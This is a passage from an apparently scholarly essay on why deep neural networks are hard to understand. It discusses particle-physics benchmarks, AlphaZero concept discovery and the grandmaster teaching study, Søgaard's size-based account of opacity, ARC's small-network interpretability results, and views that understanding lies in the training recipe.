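Baldi and his co-authors compared a deep network, with five layers of 300 units, with two methods that physicists already used. These were a shallow network, with one hidden layer, and boosted decision trees, which combine many small flowcharts. They scored each method by the chance that it ranks a random signal collision above a random background collision, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect method would score 1.

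| Method | Low-level features only | High-level features only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted decision trees | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Shallow network | 0.733 | 0.777 | 0.816 |
| Deep network | 0.880 | 0.800 | 0.885 |

The older methods did better with the seven masses than with the raw measurements, so they benefited from the physicists' work. But adding the masses to the raw measurements raised the deep network's score by only 0.005. The number of parameters didn't explain the difference, since a shallow network with slightly more parameters than the deep one scored only 0.790 on the raw measurements. In a sample with 100 signal and 1,000 background collisions, the shallow network with both the raw measurements and the masses would have given a discovery significance of 3.7 standard deviations. The deep network would have given 5.0, the level at which particle physicists usually announce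 a discovery.

Baldi and colleagues plausibly infer that deep networks are "automatically discovering the insight contained in the high-level features", but the scores don't prove it. A network could get similar scores without computing the seven masses if it computed something else that carried the same information. In a separate test, they trained networks to calculate the masses from the raw measurements. Deep networks did this more accurately than a linear formula and slightly more accurately than a shallow network. This shows that a deep network can learn to calculate the masses when trained to do so, but it doesn't show whether the classifier calculated them.

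The gap between 0.800 and 0.880 is more interesting for Boge's purposes. The deep network found information in the raw measurements that the seven masses leave out. The physicists found that many of the collisions it selected had masses typical of the signal, but it also kept collisions with other masses that the shallow network tended to reject. The benchmark doesn't show whether the information it used to keep those collisions is unfamiliar to physicists or is a combination of angles and tags that they could easily name.

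The same team's second test, on hypothetical supersymmetric particles, showed a smaller advantage for deep networks. The best deep network scored 0.876 with low-level features alone and 0.879 with the physicists' features added, while the shallow network scored 0.867 and 0.875. The shallow network did slightly better with only the low-level features than with only the physicists' features. So how much a deep network finds that other methods miss depends heavily on the problem. Still, the Higgs result was not an isolated one. The review *Deep Learning and its Application to LHC Physics* (2018) describes several later studies in which deep networks with low-level features beat shallow networks with features that physicists had designed.

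### When nobody has the concept

In these benchmarks the physicists had simulated the collisions themselves, so they knew which quantities ought to matter. Boge is more concerned about searches in which nobody knows what to expect. For such searches, physicists can train an autoencoder, a network that compresses collisions and reconstructs them, without labelling which collisions are interesting. Collisions that it reconstructs badly are unusual in some way. In simulated data, Farina, Nakai and Shih found that this method can work even if the training data contain a few of the unusual collisions.

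If such a network flagged some real collisions that fitted no existing theory, physicists would have made a discovery, but they would have to describe it with the concepts they already had, which might be the wrong ones. This has happened before without neural networks. The Rydberg formula predicted the wavelengths of light that hydrogen gives off but didn't explain them. Niels Bohr could explain them only by assuming that electrons keep to certain orbits, which made no sense in the physics of his day.

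Boge doesn't predict that this will happen with a network. He thinks the danger is greatest when scientists explore without much theory, train the network without labels, get an unexpected finding, and need radically new concepts to understand it.

Boge later named a more general version of this worry the Actually Smart Hans Problem. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to people's body language, and machine-learning researchers use his name for networks that rely on accidental cues. An actually smart Hans would be a network that relies on properties that remain reliable on new data but that no person has a concept for. He discusses AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. In a 2020 contest, its predictions were as accurate as laboratory measurements in two thirds of the test cases. But people do have concepts for at least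 part of what such systems learn. When DeepMind's researchers traced the predictions of the previous AlphaFold back to its inputs, they found that it was using information about secondary structure, the local folds that biologists already knew to be important.

The essential opacity that Humphreys described comes mostly from speed and the number of steps. He later added *representational opacity*, where a representation inside a machine may match no concept familiar to people. A network could use only familiar concepts but have far too many steps for anyone to follow, while a much smaller one could depend on a quantity that nobody has a name for. More time to study the printout might not help people understand the smaller network. The owner of Weinberg's computer tape had the same difficulty with turbulence.

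Representational opacity could be temporary, because people can learn new concepts, as physicists did after Bohr. In 2025, the philosopher Vincent Müller made a stronger claim, that some opacity to experts would remain even after research. To support this claim, one would need a reason to think that experts not only lack the right concepts now but could not acquire them.

### Whether hidden units stand for anything

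One objection to Boge is that hidden units often track things people can name. In image-recognition networks, some units respond to edges or to particular colours. Even in the exclusive-or network, the unit h₂ responds only when both inputs are on.

Boge replies that models are tools that people use. In his view, a unit that responds to edges becomes part of a scientific model only when a scientist interprets it that way, and talk of a model inside the network is a metaphor. Interpreting the units might still suggest a new model.

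This reply defends the claim that nobody assigned meanings to the weights, but it is hard to reconcile with Boge's worry about undiscovered properties. If a network can outdo physicists by detecting something they have missed, its activations carry information about the world whether or not anyone has interpreted them. Boge seems to accept this in his later paper. He proposes that networks develop *functional concept proxies*, parts that give them some of the abilities that concepts give people, although these parts fail in ways that show they are not full concepts.

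The philosopher Eamon Duede, in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023), is sceptical of both sides. He accepts that a network as a whole represents its subject, because people take its inputs and outputs to stand for real things, but he sees no good reason to believe that the hidden units stand for anything in particular. He discusses a network that predicts how stable a material will be. Its builders saw that the early layers grouped chemical elements roughly as the periodic table does, and concluded that the network had learned essential knowledge of chemistry. Duede thinks they had assumed this from the start. Similarly, people who see a picture that highlights an eagle's beak might be tempted to say that the network has the concept of a beak, though it may be using a statistical shortcut.

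Duede also objects to the claim that hidden units carry concepts too complex for humans to grasp. He argues that it needs at least as much evidence as the claim that they carry ordinary concepts. If nobody could interpret these concepts even in principle, it is hard to see what reason anyone could have for believing in them. The objection is weaker against Boge, who can point to the extra accuracy as a sign that the network has found something, than against anyone who says that what it found is a concept.

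Emily Sullivan argues that networks represent the world much as highly simplified toy models do. Kieval, in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, replies that scientists use the two differently. They reason from parts of a toy model to parts of the world, as people do with the dots in Schelling's model of segregation, but they just run a typical network and accept its output. Kieval adds that finding out what the hidden units respond to would mainly explain the network, and wouldn't necessarily help scientists reason about the world.

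Kieval makes an exception for networks whose architecture reflects a theory of the subject. AlphaFold2's designers, for example, built in a constraint based on the triangle inequality, which says that the distance between two points can't be longer than a detour through a third. He argues that choices like this give scientists some reason to believe that the network has learned real structure, even if they can't tell what its internal representations contain. That may be a good reason to trust AlphaFold2 more than an off-the-shelf network. But it does little to reduce w-opacity, since a biologist who knows about the constraint still doesn't know what the network learned within it.

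### Familiar concepts in chess networks

Chess is a good test of these ideas because players have named its concepts over centuries and computers play far better than people. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. It combines a network, which suggests moves and evaluates positions, with a search through possible continuations. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could accurately predict many human chess concepts from the network's activations, so a network can acquire information about human concepts without being taught them.

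This doesn't rule out unfamiliar concepts, since researchers who test for a list of concepts can find only those on the list. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, by Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, examined where familiar concepts are found in a different chess program, an 18-layer network with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. The researchers tested for six concepts, such as control of the centre. Their best method for detecting whether a position illustrated a concept was up to 85% accurate in the early layers, but typically only 50% to 65% accurate by layer 15.

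Lomasov and colleagues describe the deeper layers as drifting towards "alien representations". This is one possible explanation for the failure to find human concepts there, but that failure is only weak evidence of non-human concepts. The later layers have to select a move, and by then the network may no longer need information about who controls the centre. That information could also still be present in a form the tests didn't detect.

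### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on whether people can learn such concepts. The researchers looked for concepts in AlphaZero that chess players don't have, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

They treated a concept as a direction in the network's activations, which is a list of numbers v, most of them zero. Multiplying v with the activations z and adding up the results shows how strongly the concept is present. To find candidates, they took the line of play that AlphaZero's search favoured in a position, along with worse lines that it had considered, and looked for a v that satisfied

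v · z(favoured line) ≥ v · z(worse line)

at every step. They also allowed the reverse, for plans that avoid something. They concentrated on positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, in the hope of finding ideas that it had learned late in training.

Most candidates were useless or already familiar, so the researchers first tested whether each one could be taught to a machine. They looked for an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions involving the concept, trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then kept only concepts that they could reconstruct better from the network's activations on AlphaZero's games than from its activations on human games, which removed 27.1% of the remainder.

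The four grandmasters were all current or former world champions. Each first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four of the concepts, with four puzzles per concept. Next they studied AlphaZero's solutions, without names or explanations for the concepts. Finally they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
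|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four improved. Of the 13 concepts, the players did better on eight, the same on three and worse on two.

This is encouraging, but four players and about a hundred answers are a small sample. Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept. They acknowledge that the puzzles varied in difficulty and that the players may have learned only to look for stranger moves, though they think this is less likely for players who search for unusual ideas all the time. A comparison group that studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions would have helped to test this. The researchers did make that comparison with their machine students, and training on examples of a concept worked much better than training on random positions.

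The filtering also limits how much the result bears on Müller's claim. The researchers deliberately chose concepts that a machine could learn from a few examples, so the players' success is little evidence about concepts that can't be taught this way. But if the players really learned the concepts, their success does show that humans can grasp some concepts they don't yet have.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster wanted to put a bishop on a natural central square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move near the enemy king before putting it there. This seemingly wasteful detour weakens the king's position enough that White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better. Chess players are familiar with provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but they don't normally combine the two like this for a long-term advantage. The grandmaster solved none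 of the four puzzles for this concept at first and two of the four new ones after studying.

Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't clear exactly what the positions for this concept have in common. The grandmaster seems to have learned to use an idea that neither the player nor the researchers could fully put into words. In chess this is good enough, because the point of the game is to find the right move. It would be less satisfying for Boge's physicists. If they learned from examples to recognize the collisions a network would flag, they still wouldn't know which particle or force was responsible.

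## The view that networks are opaque only because they are large

Boge worries about properties that a network uses but nobody has a concept for. Søgaard, in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks* (2024), doubts that networks are hard to follow because their numbers are unlabelled. He considers five properties that writers have blamed for opacity and concludes that only size is enough to stop experts from explaining a network's outputs.

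### Søgaard's test

In Søgaard's terms, a network is *inference-opaque* if experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it gives the outputs it does for its inputs. It is *training-opaque* if they cannot say how, in general, the training data led to its parameters. These are nearly the same as prediction opacity and learning opacity, but Søgaard's definitions add two important qualifications, "in general" and "upon inspection".

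He compares the two kinds of explanation to two ways a doctor might explain a cancer diagnosis. The doctor could point to a patch on the scan that looks like a tumour, or say that earlier patients with the same symptoms had cancer.

To find what makes networks opaque, Søgaard takes a model that everyone finds transparent, adds one property, and asks whether the model has become opaque. If it has, that property is sufficient for opacity. He points out that the reverse method, removing properties from a network one at a time until it becomes clear, fails if opacity has more than one cause. Shortening a book's sentences, for example, won't make it easy to read if its subject is also hard.

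He starts from two kinds of model. One is a small decision tree, which asks whether an object is red and then whether it is a cylinder. Red cylinders and blue boxes get a 1, while red boxes and blue cylinders get a 0. (With "red" and "box" as the two inputs, this is the exclusive-or function again.)

The other is a small *Naive Bayes* classifier, which counts how common each property is under each label and treats the properties as independent. It then adds up the evidence:

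log odds of label 1 = log [P(1) / P(0)] + Σ log [P(xᵢ | 1) / P(xᵢ | 0)]

Suppose the two labels are equally common, and 90% of the objects labelled 1 are boxes, while half of the objects labelled 0 are boxes. A new box then gets a 1 and a new cylinder gets a 0. Each further property adds a term to the sum, and that term doesn't depend on the other properties.

### The five suspects

A Naive Bayes classifier can sort film reviews into positive and negative by their words. A 50-word review might contain four positive words and two negative ones, and a person can explain the result by saying that the four outweigh the two. As reviews get longer, they eventually contain more relevant words than anyone can hold in short-term memory. Søgaard expects many machine-learning researchers to object that one can still go through the words one by one, since each contributes separately. He replies that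 this helps only if a few words decide the result, and often they don't. Most people would also get lost in a decision tree with millions of nested conditions. Size is therefore sufficient for inference-opacity. It isn't sufficient for training-opacity, because even in a huge Naive Bayes classifier each number comes from a simple count.

Computing with continuous numbers rather than discrete symbols does not by itself make a model opaque, though other writers blame this *continuity* for the opacity of networks. Naive Bayes computes with probabilities, and a decision tree that tests a person's height and age is easy to follow.

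*Nonlinearity* is a more serious suspect. Søgaard notes that the small decision tree is already nonlinear, and that simple tax systems use thresholds much like those in a network. He then puts two threshold functions in a row:

f(x) = 3x + 4 if x > 30, otherwise x
g(x) = 4f(x) + 3 if f(x) > 15, otherwise x

If x is 15 or less, it exceeds neither threshold, and the result is x. If x is above 15 but no more than 30, only g changes it, and the result is 4x + 3. If x is above 30, the result is 4(3x + 4) + 3, which is 12x + 19. So 10 gives 10, 20 gives 83 and 40 gives 499. Tracing three or more thresholds would take longer, but Søgaard thinks a chain becomes opaque only when it is long, and a long chain is a large model.

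By *instrumentality*, Søgaard means that the hidden units have no assigned meaning. He compares them to combined variables like mass, which is volume times density. A small decision tree that tests an object's mass is still transparent. But this is a weak test of Boge's worry, because people already know what mass is. If the tree tested volume cubed minus 1.7 times density instead, an expert could say exactly how it reached each output and still not know what this quantity corresponds to in the world. The tree would be transparent by Søgaard's standard but have Boge's w-opacity.

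The last possible cause is *incrementality*, or training on small batches of examples in some order. It can't cause inference-opacity, because a network's random starting weights could by luck be identical to the weights another network reached through training, and the two networks would be equally easy to explain. But it does cause training-opacity. Suppose a perceptron, an early kind of network with a single unit, should give a positive weighted total for both (1, 0) and (1, 1). Its weights start at zero, and training adds an example to them whenever that example's total isn't positive.

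| Order of the examples | Weights after the first | Weights after the second | Total for a new input (−1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), then (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | −1 |
| (1, 1), then (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 |

Trained on the same two examples in different orders, the two perceptrons end up with different weights and give different outputs for the new input. Larger networks are trained on far more examples, in a random order that engineers may not record. Søgaard therefore counts even a network with two parameters as training-opaque. He makes an exception for procedures that guarantee the same result whatever the order of the examples, such as ID5R, which builds decision trees.

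| Property added to a transparent model | Enough for inference-opacity? | Enough for training-opacity? |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Yes | No |
| Continuity | No | No |
| Nonlinearity | No | No |
| Instrumentality | No | No |
| Incrementality | No | Yes, unless the order makes no difference |

Søgaard admits that he hasn't proved size to be the only source of inference-opacity, since there could be other sources he didn't consider. But he has found no small inference-opaque model in the literature, and he conjectures that none exist.

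### Short explanations and faithful ones

If networks are opaque only because they are large, making them linear or their values discrete won't be enough for people to understand them. Pruning won't be enough either. Søgaard mentions methods that remove 19 out of every 20 parameters with little loss in performance, but a network with a million parameters would still have 50,000 left. People would need a much smaller model that behaves like the large one. The smaller that model is, the more it will get wrong, just as a half-page summary of *The Lord of the Rings* has to leave out more than a full-page one.

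He writes this trade-off as a quantity to minimize:

cost = Σ (difference between the explanation's output and the network's) + λ × (number of nonzero parameters in the explanation)

The number λ sets how much brevity matters. The exclusive-or network is small enough to try this on, using squared differences over the four inputs.

| Explanation | Nonzero parameters | Total difference | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
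| The network itself | 7 | 0 | 7λ |
| "Count the inputs that are on" | 2 | 4 | 4 + 2λ |
| "Always 0.5" | 1 | 1 | 1 + λ |

When λ is below one sixth, the network itself scores best of the three. When λ is higher, "always 0.5" scores best, although it explains nothing. The count never scores best, even though it describes half of what the network does. Because the formula compares outputs, a short model can score well even if it works very differently from the network. The formula is a reasonable way to look for a compact substitute, but someone would still have to check whether the substitute works the same way as the network.

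Søgaard is less hopeful about training-opacity. He calculates that summarizing how a network with n parameters was trained on m batches would mean covering at least m × n² interactions, which is 10¹⁸ for a million parameters and a million batches. He suggests instead predicting the finished network from a few dozen characteristics of the dataset, though this leaves out what happened during training.

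### Large models that are easy to explain

If a model stored the multiplication table up to 1,000 × 1,000 as a million parameters, anyone who can multiply could explain every output. So a large number of parameters does not make a model opaque if the parameters follow a simple rule. Søgaard could answer that the rule is itself a small model, and he does say that small models can often summarize the behaviour of very large ones. But then the opacity comes from the lack of a short description rather than from the number of parameters.

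A decision tree with a million possible endings can be arranged so that each input passes through only 20 tests, because 20 yes-or-no questions have more than a million possible combinations of answers. No one could take in the whole tree, so it is inference-opaque in Søgaard's sense. But a list of 20 conditions is enough to explain how the tree got from a particular loan application to a rejection. The tree's size makes it opaque only because Søgaard's definition requires an explanation "in general".

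To show that other methods share the supposedly special properties of deep networks, he lists *online random forests*, which combine the votes of many decision trees and learn from examples as they arrive. He marks them as large but says that people usually consider them transparent. If both are true, this example also shows that size isn't sufficient for opacity. A few lines later he claims only that *small* online random forests are clearly transparent, which fits his theory better.

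### Small networks that are hard to explain

The conjecture that no small model is inference-opaque now has some direct tests. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies how to explain neural networks, published *AlgZoo*, a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. One family takes a list of numbers and is trained to output the position of the second largest.

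| Length of the list | Hidden units | Parameters | Accuracy | How well ARC understood it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | All but about 1 in 13,000 | Fully |
| 3 | 4 | 32 | 98.5% | More or less fully |
| 10 | 16 | 432 | 95.3% | Partly |

In the largest of the three, ARC found that one unit approximately stores the largest number up to two steps back, and that others compare the latest number with earlier ones. This accounted for five of the 16 units. Most of the other 11 have dense connections that the researchers couldn't untangle. They also designed their own network for the task, with 22 hidden units and 99% accuracy, but couldn't match most of the trained network's units to it. Readers who later took up the problem explained more of how the trained network works, but still only in part.

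ARC's standard for understanding is much stricter than Søgaard's. The researchers want to calculate a network's accuracy from its weights, without running it on examples, and they count against an explanation both its length and anything it leaves unexplained. For the ten-parameter network, the total was about 40 bits, roughly the information in 40 coin tosses. That was plausibly no more information than training had needed to pick out those weights, so they called the explanation a full understanding. An expert could fail this test on the 432-parameter network and still give a decent general account of why it works. But nobody at ARC could give a complete account, because 11 units remained largely unexplained.

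Søgaard contrasts older machine-learning models, such as spam filters, which had hundreds or thousands of parameters, with modern networks, which have millions or billions. By that comparison, 432 parameters is small. He might object that it isn't, because nobody can hold that many in mind. But if "small" means "small enough for an expert to understand", the conjecture is true by definition. To be informative, it needs a size limit that doesn't depend on whether anyone has managed to explain the model.

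Whether a network is opaque "upon inspection" also depends on how long the inspection may take. ARC analyzed the ten-parameter network with a short mathematical proof, which takes much more than a glance at the weights, and researchers had to work hard to explain a small network trained to do addition. Some very small networks are therefore opaque if inspection means a few minutes with the weights, but some large ones might not be if it can include months of research.

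ARC solved the ten-parameter network by dividing its possible inputs into regions where the output is a simple linear formula, and checking each region. The number of regions can grow exponentially with depth, so this soon becomes hopeless. A single repeated layer is enough to see why:

t(x) = 2 max(x, 0) − 4 max(x − ½, 0)

As x goes from 0 to 1, t(x) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. A network of ten of these layers needs only about 60 parameters, but its output rises and falls in 1,024 straight pieces. An input of 0.3 gives 0.8, while 0.301 gives 0.224. An expert can describe the whole network in a sentence and work out any output by hand, so it is probably transparent by Søgaard's definition. It fails Feynman's test because nobody can estimate the output for a given input without doing the arithmetic.

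### Size combined with nonlinearity

A Naive Bayes classifier with 432 parameters would be tedious to read, but each parameter means the same thing regardless of the others. ARC's network with 432 parameters is much harder to explain. The two are the same size, so something else must account for the difference. Søgaard's test would not detect it, because he adds nonlinearity only to models so small that it makes them little harder to explain.

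He anticipates the objection that networks are opaque because they have several of the five properties at once. He replies that not all networks have all five, since some leave out nonlinear functions and others use binary values. This reply doesn't help much. Without nonlinear functions, many layers can do no more than one, so these are hardly the networks that people find baffling. His random forests show at most that instrumentality and incrementality are harmless together in a small model, while most people worry about the combination of size and nonlinearity.

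The philosopher John Zerilli takes a view of this kind in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*. He calls a model *fathomable* if a person can contemplate all of it at once and work through its calculations in a reasonable time, and *intelligible* if a person can inspect it, even if only bit by bit. He thinks a large linear model stops being fathomable but stays intelligible, because only the limits of human memory and attention get in the way. A deep network is neither, because its inputs interact in too many ways for anyone to separate their effects. It is merely *tractable*, meaning that every step is a well-defined computation.

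Søgaard objects that simple nonlinear rules can be perfectly clear. He imagines a rule that outputs "confident" when a small Naive Bayes classifier gives a probability above 0.8 or below 0.2, and "not confident" otherwise. He says Zerilli would have to call this rule unintelligible because it is nonlinear. That seems to misread Zerilli, who says that linearity is enough to keep a model intelligible, not that it is necessary. Zerilli's own table lists random forests and boosted decision trees, which are nonlinear, as intelligible.

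Søgaard's other objection is better. Researchers have shown how to translate networks into decision trees, so he asks how trees can be open to inspection if networks are not. He thinks only size can resolve this. But the translation can make a model much larger. A decision tree for the ten repeated layers would need a separate ending for each of 1,024 pieces, although the network has only about 60 parameters. So if size explains why the tree is hard to read, the relevant size is the tree's, which depends on how the network's nonlinear parts combine.

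Søgaard partly concedes this in a footnote. He notes that for some tasks, a network with one hidden layer needs 2ᴺ⁻¹ + 1 parameters, where N is the number of inputs, while a deeper network needs only a number proportional to N. With 30 inputs, the shallow network would need more than 500 million. He accepts that depth adds complexity through interactions and that some parameters play more complicated roles than others, but he still maintains that opacity comes from size. If opacity depended only on the number of parameters, the shallow network should be far more opaque than the deep one.

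Computer scientists have studied how a model's structure matters by working out how the time needed to answer questions about the model grows with its size. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares models with yes-or-no inputs and outputs. In the table, "easy" means that some method can answer the question in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. "Hard" means that no such method exists if standard assumptions, such as P ≠ NP, hold.

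| Question about an output | Linear model | Decision tree | Network with max units |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change to the input that would alter it? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| What is the smallest set of input values that guarantees it? | Easy | Hard | Harder still |
| If some inputs are unknown, how many ways of filling them in give a "yes"? | Hard | Easy | Hard |

For a linear model, a computer can find the smallest change by flipping the most influential inputs until the output changes. In a network, flipping two inputs together can have an effect that neither has alone, so in the worst case there may be no method much faster than trying combinations. With 50 inputs, there are about 10¹⁵ combinations. Barceló and colleagues also proved that some questions are harder to answer for deeper networks than for shallow ones.

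Even a pair of simple models can be hard to explain. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, studied models that combine the votes of several smaller ones. With just two linear models, every type of explanation they considered was hard to compute, but with a small number of decision trees, several types could be computed efficiently. This is fairly close to Søgaard's own test, since it starts with a transparent model and adds one thing, and the result depends on the kind of model.

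Søgaard can still point out that these problems become hard only as the number of inputs grows, so the results don't produce a small opaque model. The results also measure how long a computer takes, and Barceló and colleagues don't claim that this is the same as how well a person understands. A computer might quickly find the smallest set of words that guarantees a linear model's verdict on a long review, but that set might contain 4,000 words. Søgaard makes the same point about large Naive Bayes classifiers. Still, the results show that the difficulty grows much faster with size in some models than in others.

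They also raise some problems for Zerilli's view. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) compares questions about one decision with questions about a model's decisions in general. For a linear model, it is easy to find the smallest set of inputs that settles one decision, but hard to find a set that settles every decision. So engineers may be able to understand each output of a large linear model and still be unable to give the general account that Søgaard asks for.

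### What the model is for

Søgaard treats transparency as a property of how a model computes, but it might instead depend on what people want from the model. In 1949 the economist Bill Phillips built a machine in which water ran between tanks to represent money moving through the economy. Students could learn economics by watching the water because the tanks and pipes stood for known parts of the economy. Without the labels, the plumbing would be just as easy to inspect, but students could no longer learn economics from it.

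This is a good objection to the claim that making a network smaller would be enough for science, but it is less of a problem for what Søgaard set out to explain. In *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models* (2022), Emily Sullivan distinguishes the external problem of connecting a model to what it models from the internal problem of knowing how the model makes its inferences. Søgaard says he deals only with the internal problem.

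Purpose matters for the internal problem too. If a large linear model refuses someone a loan, that person may only want to know whether a higher income would have helped, which they can learn from a single weight. A regulator who wants to know which kinds of applicant the model tends to refuse needs to understand many weights together. Sullivan adds that people should demand more transparency about a model's inferences when a mistake would do more harm. A network that is transparent enough for choosing songs could therefore be the same size as one that is too opaque for choosing cancer treatments.

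## The view that knowing how a network was trained is understanding enough

The code that produces a trained network is usually short, even though the network's weights are hard to follow. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, the neuroscientists Lillicrap and Kording (2019) write that fewer than 100 lines can define a network that learns to recognize objects. Students learn to understand such code in an ordinary course and, as *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) notes, often have to write parts of it themselves. But Lillicrap and Kording know nobody who feels they grasp how the finished network tells a cat from a dog. They conclude that, at least for now, people understand networks best through the architecture, the learning rule and the loss. They also advise neuroscientists to ask how the brain learns to work instead of how it works.

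### Tic-tac-toe and Go

Lillicrap and Kording's argument depends on compressibility, meaning whether a short description can replace a long one without losing much. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody knows a short way to judge a position in Go. People have written instruction books that try to reduce the game to rules, mostly without success. Any small set of rules leaves out a lot that would still improve a player's game. Go has about 10¹⁶⁰⁰ fairly plausible games, so a rule that excluded half of them would hardly help.

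Lillicrap and Kording think that recognizing objects is more like Go than like tic-tac-toe. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that they are red in a famous song. No general principle yields these facts, so a person or a network has to learn them from the world. People know roughly 30,000 categories of objects. When Lillicrap and Kording wrote, researchers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, below about 100,000 parameters, and people could not make sense of even the compressed versions.

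Some proponents of this view divide a network into principles, which fit into a few equations, and data, which nobody can pass on by describing it. They also argue that someone who has only the trained weights can do little with them beyond the original task, while someone who knows the training recipe can change it and train a network for another task. This is a good reason for engineers to care more about the recipe than the weights.

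Incompressible data may not explain why the weights are hard to understand. AlphaZero learned Go and chess by playing against itself, so its training data came from the rules of the game and its own moves. In principle, a short program and a list of random numbers determine all its weights, which makes them highly compressible in the computer scientist's sense. But people who want to know the reason for a move need a description that is quick to use as well as short, and the program doesn't help them because the only way to get from it to the move is to repeat the training.

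Something too complex to summarize can also have parts that are easy to describe, just as an encyclopedia can't be summarized without losing most of it but has a short entry on balloons. If networks are at all like this, there could be a short explanation of how a network reaches one output, even though no short explanation covers all its outputs.

Lillicrap and Kording accept that someone may yet find a language that describes trained networks compactly. They suggest that programmers should be able to use such a language to write a powerful network without training it. The AI agents that wrote an 865-line model of the visual cortex made a start on this, with mixed results. Lillicrap and Kording also consider the possibility that no compact description exists for complex tasks, and think researchers might look for a proof of that.

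### Whether the mystery is only a feeling

In the workshop talk *What does it mean to 'understand' what a neural network is doing?*, the psychologist Tal Yarkoni goes further and doubts that networks are as mysterious as people claim. He calls the common complaint that we hardly understand what networks learn a "mysterian" view, and finds it surprising because the people who make it plainly understand an enormous amount about their networks. Like Lillicrap and Kording, he would mostly set aside what a network represents and study its architecture and algorithms.

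Yarkoni gives a fuller argument in an essay about the brain, *If we already understood the brain, would we even know it?* (2018). Neuroscientists often claim that almost nothing is known about the brain, although each of them knows a great deal about it. Yarkoni thinks they confuse what they know collectively with what one person can hold in mind. If a library held every fact about the brain, no reader could absorb it all, and scientists would go on asking questions whose answers were already there.

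Some of those questions may also have no answer of the kind they want. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and researchers have spent a century looking for a single ability that explains this. Yarkoni thinks there isn't one, because many unrelated causes that all push scores in the same direction would produce the same pattern. He imagines a distant successor to today's networks trying to explain its own intelligence to a neuroscientist, who keeps interrupting to ask for the core principles. The machine replies that there are none in the sense he means, and that he would have to hold several thousand pieces of information in mind at once to follow the real explanation.

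The full answer to "how does this network recognize cats?" might be thousands of small regularities in photographs with no theme connecting them. A person who demanded a theme would never be satisfied, but Yarkoni is right that this dissatisfaction is poor evidence that something is missing.

But the ability to predict is better evidence than the feeling. Someone who understands the exclusive-or network can say what will happen if h₂ is deleted, while someone who knows only how a large network was trained usually can't answer such questions about it. The answers aren't in the published literature either. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center had the weights and the training task of their 432-parameter network, and they still couldn't explain most of its 16 units. Yarkoni himself accepts that the field's combined knowledge is not enough to answer many questions about the brain, and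 questions about how large networks reach their outputs seem to be of the same kind.

His advice to look for explanations at a lower level is also less useful for artificial networks. A neuroscientist who gives up on finding the purpose of a brain network can still learn something new by studying the shape of its neurons. In an artificial network, the lowest level is the arithmetic, which engineers already know completely.

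### Knowing the rule without foreseeing the result

The recipe view also assumes that people understand training. In *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, Stein and Raidl (2026) argue that people don't. Søgaard's training-opacity concerns how the data led to the final parameters. Stein and Raidl ask more broadly why the weights move as they do during training, including how fast the network learns and what kind of solution it reaches.

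Stein and Raidl compare training to the complex systems that natural scientists study. A weather forecaster can't measure the air exactly and may have the wrong equations. An engineer with the code, the settings and the data has neither problem, because the learning algorithm exactly describes how the weights change. But Stein and Raidl think that to understand training, a person must also be able to anticipate its general course without calculating it, and to steer it. This is close to de Regt's criterion of intelligibility, applied to learning instead of to a theory.

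They illustrate sensitivity to starting conditions with the logistic map, a formula from population biology:

xₙ₊₁ = r xₙ(1 − xₙ)

Here xₙ is the size of a population in generation n, on a scale from 0 to 1, and r is its growth rate. With r = 4, two populations that start at almost the same size soon differ widely in size.

| Generation | Starting at 0.51 | Starting at 0.52 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9996 | 0.9984 |
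| 2 | 0.0016 | 0.0064 |
| 4 | 0.025 | 0.099 |
| 6 | 0.357 | 0.918 |
| 8 | 0.302 | 0.842 |
| 10 | 0.530 | 0.996 |

Nothing about the formula is hidden, but nobody could guess the last row from the first without doing the steps.

Stein and Raidl name three features of training that make it hard to predict. Sensitivity to initialization most resembles the behavior of the logistic map, though they describe it as sensitivity to the method for drawing the starting weights, not to their exact values. In one study, changing the range of the random starting weights changed the error on new data by up to 12 percentage points. In another, a network that learned with one spread of starting weights failed to learn with a different one.

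Stein and Raidl may draw too much pessimism from these examples. They write that engineers have few principled guidelines for choosing starting weights and often have to guess, but theorists can derive at least one such guideline. If the typical size of the starting weights is inversely proportional to the square root of a layer's width, the signals passing through the network neither die out nor explode. Theorists have studied the size of the starting weights because it affects training a great deal, and they now know quite a lot about it.

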